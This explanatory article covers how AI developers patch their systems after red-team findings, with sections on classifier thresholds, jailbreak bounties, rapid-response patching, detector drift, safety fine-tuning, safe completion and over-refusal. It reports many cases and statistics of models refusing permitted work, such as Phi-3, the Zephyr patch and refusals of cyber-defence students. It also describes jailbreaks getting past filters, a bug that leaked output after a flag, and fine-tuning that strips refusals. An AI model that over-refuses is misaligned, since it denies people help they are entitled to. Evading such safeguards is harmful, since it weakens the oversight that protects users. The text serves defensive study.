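Suppose a developer has held out 20,000 harmless conversations and will accept false positives on 0.05% of them, or ten conversations. It ranks the conversations by the filter's score and sets the threshold just above the eleventh-highest score, so the filter flags only the top ten. Because the estimate is based on only ten conversations, the true false-positive rate across all traffic could by chance be anywhere from about 0.025% to 0.09%.

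The conversations used to set the threshold also have to be harmless. If 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful, an unchecked sample of 20,000 will contain about two harmful ones, and a good classifier will rank them near the top. They will take up two of the ten places above the threshold, pushing it higher than the developer intended. Someone should therefore read the highest-scoring conversations before the threshold is set.

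With two classifiers, the developer must choose both thresholds together. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits. The classifiers could add no more than 0.5 percentage points to the false positive rate on long conversations from WildChat, a public collection of exchanges with ChatGPT. The rate could not exceed 5% on single WildChat prompts. The classifiers could add no more than 5 points on OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal.

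### How the first Constitutional Classifiers held up

In 3,000 hours of attacks on the prototype, 183 active red-teamers found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic gave them ten prohibited questions and offered up to $15,000 for a method that worked on all ten. None of their 113 reports contained such a method, even when an answer needed only half the detail that an unprotected model would give. When Anthropic required detail comparable to the unprotected model's, no report succeeded on more than five questions.

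The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. It was far too cautious for any real product, so the red team's failure is weak evidence of how a usable filter would perform. Anthropic acknowledged this and built a version with a longer harmless list, more training data and new thresholds.

The new version was much less intrusive. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, the classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-made jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. They raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, a difference of about 19 conversations, which is too few to rule out chance, and increased computing costs by 23.7%. A successor that reads both sides of the exchange together has since replaced this design.

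In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to get answers to eight prohibited questions past a chemical-weapons filter of this kind. The filter withstood 339 participants for the first five days, but in the last two, four of them got answers to all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak. Participants had some advantages over a real attacker, notably an automatic grader that told them immediately whether an answer was detailed enough.

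Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the demonstration. In ordinary use, Anthropic says, it could investigate users who repeatedly trigger its filter and retrain the classifiers if it found a weakness. The demonstration did not test whether an update could follow the first warning signs quickly enough to stop the four.

The earlier bounty programme also showed why a developer should test the released system as a whole. The team traced one apparent universal jailbreak to a programming error that retraining would not have fixed. The error let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the output classifier had flagged the answer.

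### Learning from one example

A red-team report may contain only one working example of an attack. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a developer could build a useful patch from one example. The models used are now out of date, but the experiment is still informative because it measured how much machine-written variants of the attack contributed to the patch.

The team tested six kinds of jailbreak on three models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and two smaller ones, each protected by a classifier that screened the user's input. For each kind, a language model was given as few as one successful example, summarised how it worked, and made 1,000 attempts to apply the same approach to other harmful requests. The team retrained the classifier on these attempts and an equal number of harmless WildChat prompts. It then reset the threshold so that the system refused as often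 as it had before. Otherwise, attacks might have failed only because the filter was blocking more prompts of every kind.

After the team updated the classifier with one example of each kind of attack, further attacks of the same kinds succeeded 99.6% less often on average. The team also tested altered versions that the classifier had not seen, to imitate an attacker who adapts to the patch. These succeeded 93.6% less often.

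The machine-written variants accounted for much of the improvement. When the team trained the classifier on repeated copies of the original examples, 12% of attacks across both tests still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when it trained on the variants. The variants helped even though some were useless because the model had dropped either the harmful request or the method of attack. The team also tried a patch that needed fewer resources, in which a model wrote text-matching rules from the same examples. The rules worked well on familiar attacks but considerably worse on altered ones.

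Refusals of harmless WildChat prompts rose only slightly, but Peng and colleagues caution that this result may be too favorable. The original classifier was probably not trained on WildChat, whereas the updated one was trained on harmless prompts from it. The team also reset the threshold using training data instead of held-out prompts. Classifiers usually perform better on examples they were trained on, so refusals could rise more on other traffic.

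In real use, Anthropic's June 2026 patch for Fable 5 worked about as well against the technique that prompted it as these patches did against familiar attacks, but it also flagged more harmless coding requests.

Rapid patching has limits that better training cannot remove. The experiment assumes that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, which is often the hard part. Patching works best against misuse that needs many exchanges, which gives the developer time to respond. If one answer is enough to cause serious harm, the patch arrives too late. Attackers who know how the developer generates its variants may design attacks that the variants do not cover.

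### When a filter trains on its own labels

A filter can become less accurate even if nobody changes it, because attackers move on to new methods. This is a form of distribution shift, in which the mix of inputs a system receives differs from the mix it was built or tested on. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow et al., 2025) measured the effect using 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones, dated between February and December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later.

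Retraining every week prevented most of this decline, but labelling every prompt by hand would be far too expensive. The team therefore had the detector label each week's prompts and trained the next version as though those labels were correct. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detectors caught the following shares of jailbreaks over the whole period.

| Detector | Jailbreaks caught |
|---|---|
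| Trained once, on the first month | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly on correct labels | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.7% |

This success is surprising because a filter that trains on its own labels also learns from its mistakes. In the example with eight prompts, a filter with a threshold of 0.60 would label the harmful prompt that scored 0.48 as harmless. Retraining on that label would lower the prompt's score and make the filter more likely to miss it again. With a threshold of 0.45, the filter would label the harmless prompt that scored 0.55 as harmful, and retraining would reinforce that error.

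Self-labelling helps when attacks change slowly, because most of a week's new jailbreaks are then similar enough to older ones for the filter to label them correctly. Training on these examples exposes the next version to some new wording, so it can recognise attacks that differ a little more from the originals. If attacks change too quickly for the filter to keep labelling them correctly, the wrong labels build up.

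Piet and colleagues found that the method stopped working under several conditions. With only one week of human labels at the start, the self-trained detector could not reach a false positive rate of 0.1%. At a rate of 1%, it caught 97.5% of jailbreaks, compared with 98.0% for a detector that was never retrained. Starting with one week of labels and retraining monthly removed almost all the benefit at a false positive rate of 0.3%.

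The team also tried to save computing power by retraining only on the prompts the detector was least certain about. Using half of each week's data this way reduced the share caught at a 1% false positive rate from 99.8% to 97.8%, again just below the result for the detector that was never retrained. OpenAI had sought out uncertain prompts in 2022 with good results, but people labeled those prompts. When the detector supplies the labels, it is most likely to mislabel the prompts it is least certain about.

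Even the successful result probably overstates what a developer could expect. The team made about 3,000 of the jailbreaks by combining 76 templates with different harmful requests, sampling the templates according to their popularity on a website. Each template appeared about 40 times on average, so a detector that had learned it once could recognise it again. The team also studied only single-message jailbreaks written by people, and assumed that attackers were not trying to evade the detector.

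### Finding attacks that the filter does not recognise

Self-labelling worked poorly on two kinds of computer-generated attack that were absent from the dataset. Among the attacks that produced harmful answers, the self-trained detector caught only 10% of one kind and 14% of the other. Further retraining on its own labels would have treated most of the attacks it missed as harmless.

Piet and colleagues developed active monitoring to find such attacks by testing what a prompt does to a model instead of examining its wording. The system starts with conversations in which an existing moderation tool has flagged the model's answer as harmful. A language model separates the user's harmful request from the text around it. The system then replaces that request with ten others, each for a different kind of harm, and sends the resulting prompts to a small test model. If the answers show at least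 five kinds of harm, the surrounding text is probably a universal jailbreak.

At a false positive rate of 1%, active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful output. It caught a smaller share of all attempts, 81.5%, because it is not designed to find those that fail. On the two unfamiliar kinds of attack, it caught 51% and 79% of the attempts that had produced harmful output. It needs no labelled examples and does not lose accuracy as the wording of attacks changes. Some false alarms occurred because the moderation tool reacted to words such as "wound", and others because the test model sometimes answered harmful requests without any jailbreak.

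A false positive rate of 1% is too high for automatic blocking. If 1 conversation in 10,000 contains a successful jailbreak, the monitor would flag about 96 jailbreaks and about 10,000 harmless conversations in every million. Using its flags as training labels without review would train the filter to block many ordinary users. Piet and colleagues suggest that analysts read the flagged cases and add confirmed new attacks to the filter's training data.

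This would still save analysts a great deal of reading. In the dataset, active monitoring could detect about 43% of the jailbreaks that the self-trained detector had missed. If it found two of five missed jailbreaks in a million conversations, reviewers would read about 5,000 flagged conversations for each one they found, compared with 200,000 if they read unflagged traffic at random.

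## Changing how the model itself refuses

A content filter can stop a harmful answer without changing the model behind it. To correct the model, developers retrain it on examples of better replies. They can also add an instruction to its system prompt, which takes far less time but has a weaker effect.

### Turning a finding into training data

A finding contains a prompt and a reply that broke the policy. Retraining also requires a better reply to the same prompt. This reply may decline the dangerous part and help with the rest if the model failed to refuse, or it is a good answer if the model refused wrongly.

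Developers often have a language model write the better replies. In *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo write them, with instructions to be both safe and helpful. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's own method. The company shows a model the prompt and the written policy on that subject, tells it to consult the policy, and records its reasoning and answer. A second model discards unsafe answers. The company leaves the policy out of the finished training example so that the model learns to apply the policy without being shown it.

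A model trained only on corrected failures to refuse would refuse far too many harmless requests. Developers can therefore add harmless prompts that resemble the failing ones, as they do when they retrain a filter, and pair them with full answers. They also add general data, such as ordinary questions and coding tasks, so that the model keeps its other skills. There can be far more of this general data than of the rest. *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) notes that Meta used about ten times as much helpfulness data as safety data for Llama 2-Chat.

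### Three ways to train

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability the model gives to each token of the better reply. It does not use the bad reply.

Preference training uses both replies. A common version is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. For a prompt *x*, a preferred reply *y*⁺ and a rejected reply *y*⁻, DPO adjusts the model to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

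$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{+}\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{-}\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives to a reply, and π_ref is the probability that a frozen copy, made before this training, gives to the same reply. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how far the model can move from the frozen copy before moving further does little to reduce the loss. The loss falls when the preferred reply gains probability relative to the rejected one, with each measured against the frozen copy.

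Suppose a user asks for an email that impersonates a bank to collect passwords. The rejected reply is the email, and the preferred reply declines and explains how to recognise such messages. Before training, the model and its copy are identical, so the bracket equals 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then makes the preferred reply twice as likely and the rejected reply a quarter as likely. The bracket becomes log 8, or about 2.08, and with β at 0.1 the loss falls to 0.59.

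The loss would be the same if the preferred reply had become half as likely and the rejected reply a sixteenth as likely. DPO can therefore make a bad reply less likely without making the good one more likely, and the probability they lose goes to replies nobody labelled. The developer has to generate new replies from the trained model and read them to find out what those are.

The third method uses a graded reward. The model writes its own replies, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. This suits prompts with many acceptable answers, but the model can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes.

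### Repeated rounds of attack and retraining

*Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues, 2024) describes a "break-fix" cycle that combined supervised fine-tuning with DPO to make Microsoft's small Phi-3 models safer. In each round, one team trained several candidate models on different mixtures of safety and general data and compared them on tests of safety and general quality. An independent red team then attacked the most promising candidates, and its findings shaped the training data for the next round.

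The finished models gave 75% fewer harmful responses on average to the red team's prompts than versions without the safety training. This figure probably overstates the effect on new attacks, because the same red team's reports had guided the training. In later tests of a related model, Phi-3.5-MoE, the red team still obtained violent and sexual content, fake news and hate speech in all four languages it tried.

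The finished models also refused many harmless requests. XSTest, a public test, has 250 safe prompts, many of which sound dangerous, and 200 unsafe ones.

| Model | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (an earlier model) | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Phi-3-mini | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Meta's Llama 3 8B | 81.5% | 2.4% |

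Haider and colleagues describe a trade-off in which models that refuse more harmful prompts also tend to refuse more harmless ones. But Phi-3-medium refused more harmful prompts and fewer harmless ones than Phi-3-mini, and Llama 3 did better than either. Much of the over-refusal was therefore avoidable, at least on this test.

The MART project, run largely at Meta in 2023, automated the cycle. Ge and colleagues started with a Llama model trained to follow instructions but not specifically for safety. They trained a second model to attack this target by writing variations on prompts that had already worked. Two reward models, trained to imitate human ratings, scored the target's replies for safety and helpfulness. The team then trained the attacker on prompts that had produced unsafe replies, and the target on replies that had scored well on both measures.

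The team left many bare refusals out of the training data because they scored low for helpfulness. When a user asked for a tweet calling everyone in San Francisco a drug user, the target model's flat refusal scored 0.91 for safety but only 0.27 for helpfulness, so the team excluded it. A reply to a question about avoiding taxes scored 0.91 for safety and 0.85 for helpfulness because it warned that evasion was illegal and then suggested questions about legal ways to pay less, so the team kept it.

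The share of replies that the safety reward model judged unsafe changed as follows.

| | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test prompts | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| New prompts from the attacker | not reported | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

The 84.7% reduction in Ge and colleagues' abstract is the fall from 31.4% to 4.8%. But the reward model used to measure that fall had also selected the training replies, so the target may partly have learned what that model scores highly. Human raters found that violations fell from 17.2% to 8.0%. This reduction of just over half is still large, and it is more believable. On the attacker's new prompts, the target did no better after the second round than after the first, because the attacker was improving too.

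Helpfulness fell by 3–4% between the first and fourth rounds on the team's own test and barely changed on a public one. Neither test focused on harmless questions that sound dangerous, so wrongful refusals may have increased more than these results suggest.

### The patch to Zephyr

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues patched Zephyr-7B, a model that was helpful but often unsafe. They gave it 24,250 test questions and had GPT-3.5 Turbo rate the replies from 1 to 5. They paired each of the 3,808 replies that scored below 3 with a better one. They added these pairs to the roughly 62,000 in Zephyr's original preference data, an increase of about 6% (they report approximately 5%), then repeated the whole DPO stage on the larger set.

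The patch worked well against harmful requests. On two test sets from other researchers, the patched model gave the safer reply about 90% and 80% of the time, as scored by the team's own reward model. However, its refusals of safe XSTest prompts rose from 7 of 250 (2.8%) to 40 of 250 (16.0%).

The paper's introduction nevertheless claims that the patch did not cause exaggerated caution, because GPT-4 refused 13.2% of the same prompts and Llama-2-70B-Chat refused 26.8%. For users of Zephyr, the relevant comparison is with Zephyr before the patch, which refused far less. All the added examples corrected unsafe replies, and none were chosen to show the model which alarming-sounding questions it should still answer. The lack of such examples may explain much of the increase in refusals, though the team did not test a patch that included them.

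### Can one example repair a model?

Many developers let customers fine-tune a model, and this can weaken its refusals even when the customer's data is harmless. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to write database queries, and the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 1.5% to 18.5%. They repaired the model by training it ten times on a single example, a question about bypassing security checks followed by a short refusal. The share fell to zero, and the model wrote database queries as well as before.

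The same repair worked on models that the team had deliberately damaged with 100 harmful examples.

| Model | Harmful requests answered originally | After the damage | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The paper claims that one example can fully restore safety at no loss of usefulness. The results support the safety claim if "restore" means returning a model to roughly its original level of safety, which may be poor. Mistral, for example, still answered about one in six harmful requests after the repair. Even zero failures on a test of 330 prompts is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.9%.

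The repair also depends on which example is used. The team searched 256 candidates for one likely to restore the original refusals without harming performance on the customer's task. When the team tried other examples on a damaged Llama 2 model, a refusal about malware left the model answering 16.4% of harmful requests, while three refusals of very general requests left it answering 0.3% or fewer. OpenAI's fine-tuning service requires at least ten examples, so the repair of GPT-4.1 used ten.

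The evidence that the repair has no side effects is weaker. The team tested database queries, mathematics, summaries and general knowledge, but did not test for wrongful refusals. All three repaired models answered fewer harmful requests than the originals, which could mean they had become more inclined to refuse in general. In a related experiment, the team applied the correction directly to a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. When they made the correction too strong, the model began to reject harmless requests.

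Zhang, He and colleagues compare how different examples change the weights to explain why one example can achieve much of the same repair as many. One general refusal changed the weights in much the same direction as the full set of safety examples did on average, with an overlap of 0.75 to 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match.

If this explanation is right, the repair restores refusals that the model had already learned. That helps after a customer's fine-tuning, but most findings concern requests that the original model got wrong, and restoring its old behaviour would not correct those. The damage is also cheap to repeat. Zhang, He and colleagues cite earlier research in which ten harmful examples, costing less than $0.20, were enough to compromise an OpenAI model. A provider would have to run the repair after every fine-tuning job.

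### Safe completion

Until GPT-5, OpenAI trained its models mainly to decide whether to comply with a request or refuse it. That decision could depend heavily on wording. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 fully answered a request for technical details about igniting a fireworks compound from a distance when it read like an engineering problem, but refused a blunter request for the same details.

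With GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI introduced safe completion, which trains the model to help as much as the policy allows. The model learns to answer harmless requests in full and to give general, non-operational information when the details would be risky. If it cannot safely help even in part, it declines, briefly explains why and suggests alternatives. When given the engineering version of the fireworks question, GPT-5 withheld the specifications but referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers.

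After supervised training on such replies, the model goes through a stage of training with a graded reward. One grader scores how well a reply follows the safety policy, *s*, and another scores how helpful it is, *h*, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

$$r = h \times s$$

A reply can score high on helpfulness either by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative. With invented scores, four replies to a dual-use chemistry question might compare as follows.

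| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General explanation with safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Explanation with slightly too much detail | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Complete dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

Because the grader multiplies the scores, helpfulness cannot make up for a severe violation. If it added them, the dangerous instructions would score 1.0, almost as much as the bare refusal's 1.1.

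Safe completion suits dual-use requests because a developer usually cannot tell what a user intends, but can check how much dangerous detail an answer contains. A student who asks how a virus spreads can get an explanation without laboratory instructions. A legitimate researcher who needs those instructions won't get them either, so vetted users still need special access.

When OpenAI introduced safe-completion training, it also changed its policy on illicit behaviour. The old policy prohibited requests that sought or closely resembled advice on wrongdoing. The new one prohibits answers that would make harm materially easier, so a broad overview of common car-theft methods is now allowed. If a user states a clear intention to cause harm, the model should refuse even information it would otherwise give.

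### How well safe completion works

The clearest evidence comes from two versions of one model that differed only in their safety training: one was trained to refuse, the other to give safe completions. OpenAI had outside reviewers, who were not shown its policy, compare the two versions' replies to 2,000 ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour. The reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion version's replies as safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

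OpenAI also used a model to grade replies to about 9,000 prompts. Safe completion made replies to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same for harmless and openly malicious ones, although it did slightly worse on malicious requests about illicit behaviour. Helpfulness, which was scored only for replies graded as safe, rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a four-point scale. A bare refusal gets the lowest mark on this scale, and a reply can gain a point by adding a safety warning.

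The gains were larger when Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5's reasoning model with o3. On dual-use prompts, for instance, GPT-5's share of safe replies was 9 percentage points higher. The two models differ in many other ways, so the gains cannot all be attributed to safe completion. GPT-5's failures were also less serious. On 620 biology prompts, 14.7% of its unsafe replies posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

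The reward is based on one reply at a time, so it does not directly address a user who gathers permitted fragments of information over many conversations. Account-level monitoring is better suited to catching that.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the faster, non-reasoning GPT-5 model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations. The GPT-5 model did better on illicit behaviour, an improvement OpenAI attributes to safe completion, but significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. OpenAI's researchers read the sexual-exploitation replies and judged the violations low in severity. The company promised further work on both categories.

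Researchers have since tried to improve refusals without weakening the model's decision to refuse. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, aims to make the reply more explanatory and constructive.

### The October 2025 update on distress

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it said it was still working out how to measure conversations involving emotional dependency or mental distress, which were important but apparently rare. It was consulting clinicians on how to define and test for them. On 27 October 2025 it announced that it had updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to signs of psychosis or mania, to suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and to emotional reliance on the chatbot. A bare refusal can leave a distressed person without help, so the update had to improve the content of the replies.

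OpenAI estimated how common these conversations were by defining warning signs and measuring ChatGPT production traffic against them. It estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI claimed about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares correspond to roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The company cautioned that small differences in measurement can greatly change estimates of such rare events.

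More than 170 clinicians helped with the update by writing ideal replies, advising on what a good reply should do, and rating replies from different models. OpenAI put their rate of agreement with each other at 71–77%.

OpenAI estimated that replies falling short of its standards became 65% less common in conversations about psychosis, mania, suicide and self-harm, and 80% less common in those about emotional reliance. When replies to a set of difficult self-harm conversations were graded automatically, 91% of the new model's met the standards, up from 77% for the previous GPT-5 model. These figures measure how well replies met OpenAI's standards, not whether users came to less harm.

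Steven Adler, who once led product safety work at OpenAI, argued in the *New York Times* that the public should not have to take the company's word for such improvements. He noted that OpenAI published the prevalence figures without comparable ones for earlier months. He called for regular reports, without which outsiders can't tell whether the problem is growing or shrinking.

### Patching the system prompt

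In a system-prompt patch, the developer adds an instruction without changing the model's weights, for example to decline a certain kind of request or to stop refusing another. The developer can delete the instruction if it causes trouble.

The model weighs the instruction against everything else in the conversation, including messages from users who want the model to ignore it. OpenAI trains its models to prioritize system messages first, then instructions from outside developers, then users' messages. This training is imperfect. OpenAI reported that the faster GPT-5 model had become worse at following this order and promised a fix.

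A general instruction to be cautious can also cause many wrongful refusals. In the XSTest comparison by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, a system prompt that emphasised safety raised Llama-2-70B-Chat's refusals of safe prompts from 26.8% to 48.4%. In Ge and colleagues' work on MART, a safety instruction improved the model's replies in the first round, when it was still fairly unsafe, but in later rounds it brought no substantial improvement and tended to make the model too cautious.

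Developers can make the effect of such an instruction more lasting through context distillation. They generate replies with the instruction in place, then train the model on the same prompts and replies with the instruction removed. Ge and colleagues did this in MART's first round, keeping only replies that scored well for both safety and helpfulness.

OpenAI also followed its quick fixes for GPT-4o's flattery with retraining. For GPT-5, it scored replies for flattery during training and included the scores in the reward. On a fixed test, the flattery score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the faster GPT-5 model. In early tests on real traffic, flattery fell by 69% in replies to free users and 75% in replies to paying users.

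## Over-refusal and why patches cause it

The patch to Zephyr made the model safer but also made it refuse nearly six times as many of XSTest's safe prompts. Over-refusal means declining or blocking requests that the developer's own policy allows. The developer's policy is the standard because people disagree about what an AI system should help with, and a count based on one person's views wouldn't show whether the system works as its developer intended.

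### Errors, safety margins and disputed rules

A system may reject a harmless request because of an error, because the developer chose to block some harmless requests along with dangerous ones, or because the policy prohibits it and the user disagrees with the policy.

| | Does the policy allow the request? | Did the developer choose to block such requests? | What would end the block |
|---|---|---|---|
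| Error | Yes | No | A correction to the filter or the model |
| Safety margin | Yes | Yes | A better way to tell harmless requests from harmful ones |
| Disputed rule | No | Yes | A change of policy |

Errors and safety margins both count as over-refusal, but a disputed rule doesn't. As a clear example of a safety margin, Sharma and colleagues instruct their chemical-weapons classifier to flag every conversation in which someone tries to teach the model a cipher or a new language, whatever the messages say. A parent inventing a secret code for a treasure hunt would trigger the filter. Anthropic doesn't object to that use, but a filter that can't read a message can't rule out that it concerns weapons. The same instructions say not to be overzealous about an ordinary cake recipe, so blocking one would be an error.

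### The limits on weapons information for teenagers

OpenAI's October 2026 limits for teenagers are harder to classify because they apply "even when there's no sign of violent intent", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. Suppose a 16-year-old writing a story asks how a museum alarm detects a broken window, and ChatGPT withholds the details. The question is harmless, but ChatGPT followed the policy, so this is not an over-refusal under the definition.

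The limit is a safety margin if OpenAI would answer this teenager once it knew for certain that they meant no harm. The phrase "no sign" suggests that it might, since a teenager can hide a violent plan. But OpenAI's teen safety blueprint, described in Axios' *OpenAI unveils blueprint for teen AI safety standards* (2025), holds that ChatGPT should respond differently to a 15-year-old than to an adult, so a teenager's good intentions might not be enough. The limit is probably both a safety margin and a rule about what teenagers should learn from a chatbot. The safety margin should shrink as OpenAI gets better at recognising intent, but the rule would stay.

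The limit can also cause over-refusals in the strict sense. Engadget reports that teenagers can still use ChatGPT for help preventing or de-escalating violence, so blocking a question about how to calm a friend who has a knife would be an error.

Some adults will also run into the limit, because OpenAI estimates users' ages. CNA reports that the company has strengthened this system, which moves users it judges to be under 18 into the teen version. When the estimate is uncertain, the system defaults to the under-18 settings, according to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025). A locksmith whom the system can't confidently identify as an adult may therefore lose answers that the policy allows him, until he verifies his age. OpenAI chose this default as a safety margin, knowing that it would affect some adults.

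A developer that measures over-refusal against its own policy can lower the rate by prohibiting more. If OpenAI extended the teenage limit to everyone, the locksmith's questions would still be blocked but would no longer count as over-refusals. An over-refusal rate is therefore hard to interpret without the policy in force when it was measured.

### What a stricter filter costs

Harmful requests are so rare that a patch that slightly raises a filter's false positive rate can block many more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and blocks 0.05% of the harmless ones. After a red team finds a gap, the developer releases a patch that raises these rates to 99% and 0.2%. Each day, the patched filter catches 40 more harmful requests and blocks about 15,000 more harmless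 ones.

| Requests per day | Before the patch | After the patch | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, stopped | 950 | 990 | +40 |
| Harmful, missed | 50 | 10 | −40 |
| Harmless, blocked | about 5,000 | about 20,000 | about +15,000 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 16% | 5% | −11 points |

The patch blocks about 375 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it stops. Before the patch, the filter blocked about five harmless requests for each harmful one. Yet the developer could truthfully announce that the patch cut missed attacks by 80% and that the filter still lets through 99.8% of harmless requests.

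Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the 40 requests could lead to and how much a wrongful block harms the user. Most people would probably accept 15,000 interruptions a day to stop 40 requests for help with a nerve agent, but few would accept them to stop 40 crude jokes. A wrongful block may do little harm if a slightly weaker model answers instead, but some systems have more severe consequences. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reports that when ChatGPT flags an attempt to obtain sexual material involving children, it will remove the conversation and suspend the user's access for 24 hours. A user flagged by mistake would lose access for a day and face a very serious accusation.

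Wrongful blocks rarely fall evenly, so the average also hides how badly some users are affected. If they did fall evenly, someone who sends 20 requests a day would meet one about every 100 days before the patch and every 25 days after it. Suppose instead that 1% of harmless requests concern chemistry and that all the wrongful blocks fall on them. The filter would then block 5% of harmless chemistry requests before the patch and 20% after it. A chemist sending 20 such requests a day would go from one wrongful block a day to four, while most other users would notice nothing.

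Small increases can also add up over several patches. If a developer releases six patches that each raise the false positive rate by 0.05 percentage points, the rate goes from 0.05% to 0.35%, or about 35,000 harmless requests a day. A reviewer who compares each version only with the one before it may never object.

### Why patches make systems refuse too much

The training data for a patch starts out one-sided if it comes only from missed attacks, as Zephyr's did. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on 100 dangerous questions about laboratories and 100 harmless questions about cooking. The classifier can sort all 200 correctly by learning that laboratory questions are dangerous. It will then block a student who asks how to clean a beaker, because its training data included no harmless laboratory questions.

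A general collection of harmless examples doesn't fully solve this problem. Besides such a collection, Sharma and colleagues used training data on harmless chemistry, harmless subjects outside chemistry, and harmful subjects outside chemistry, which their classifiers were not meant to block. Leaving out any of these made the classifiers less accurate, especially the one that checks the model's answers. This suggests that a classifier needs several kinds of examples from outside a prohibited category to learn where the category ends.

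The way developers test a patch can make over-refusal worse. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) points out that most safety benchmarks count a refusal as a success. If a team tests a patch only on harmful prompts, a model that now refuses more requests of every kind will look like an improvement.

Systems also rely too heavily on alarming words. Campbell's post describes research at Scale, which supplies data and tests for AI models, on 2,390 messages from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. Student teams in this contest defend live computer systems against professional attackers, so every message came from someone with a legitimate reason to ask. The models refused 12.2% of the messages.

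| Task | Messages refused |
|---|---|
| Making systems harder to break into | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an attack | 18.9% |
| Reading system logs | 0% |

The models were 2.72 times as likely to refuse messages containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" as messages without them. Campbell concludes that the models were reacting to vocabulary, not intent. The wording probably mattered, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because messages with these words may also ask for riskier help. Since every student had a defensive purpose, the data also can't show how the models would have treated someone without one.

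Students who said that they were authorised often made a refusal more likely. When Scale's researchers removed such statements from refused messages, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Campbell doesn't explain why the starting rate was only 21.8% when models had already refused these messages, so the size of the effect is uncertain. It is plausible that claiming authorisation increases refusals, though, because anyone can make the claim. If 30% of defenders and 60% of attackers made it, the claim would double the odds that the writer was an attacker.

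*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), the paper behind Campbell's post, tested models from 2024, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, so its percentages may not describe current products. The difficulty remains, though, because a defender and an attacker can send exactly the same question about a piece of malware, and the wording doesn't show which of them sent it.

Automated systems can miss intent, so trained staff at OpenAI read flagged conversations along with the surrounding messages and the account's behaviour over time. This context sometimes helps, but people can't review every request before the model answers, and a new user's first question has no history to examine.

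### How XSTest and OR-Bench can mislead

Researchers built tests for over-refusal because ordinary prompts rarely cause it. For XSTest, published in 2023, Röttger and colleagues wrote safe prompts by hand in ten groups, each designed around a different reason a model might misread a request. One group uses words with two meanings, as in a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Others ask about historical events or use violent language figuratively. Most of the unsafe prompts resemble the safe ones but ask for something harmful, so a model can't do well on both sets by refusing everything or nothing.

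In 2024, Cui and colleagues introduced OR-Bench, a much larger test built with language models. A model wrote harmful prompts and rewrote them as requests that sound harmful but aren't, and a panel of models discarded those that still seemed dangerous. The test has about 80,000 prompts in ten categories, including a harder subset of roughly 1,000 that strong models of the time tended to refuse.

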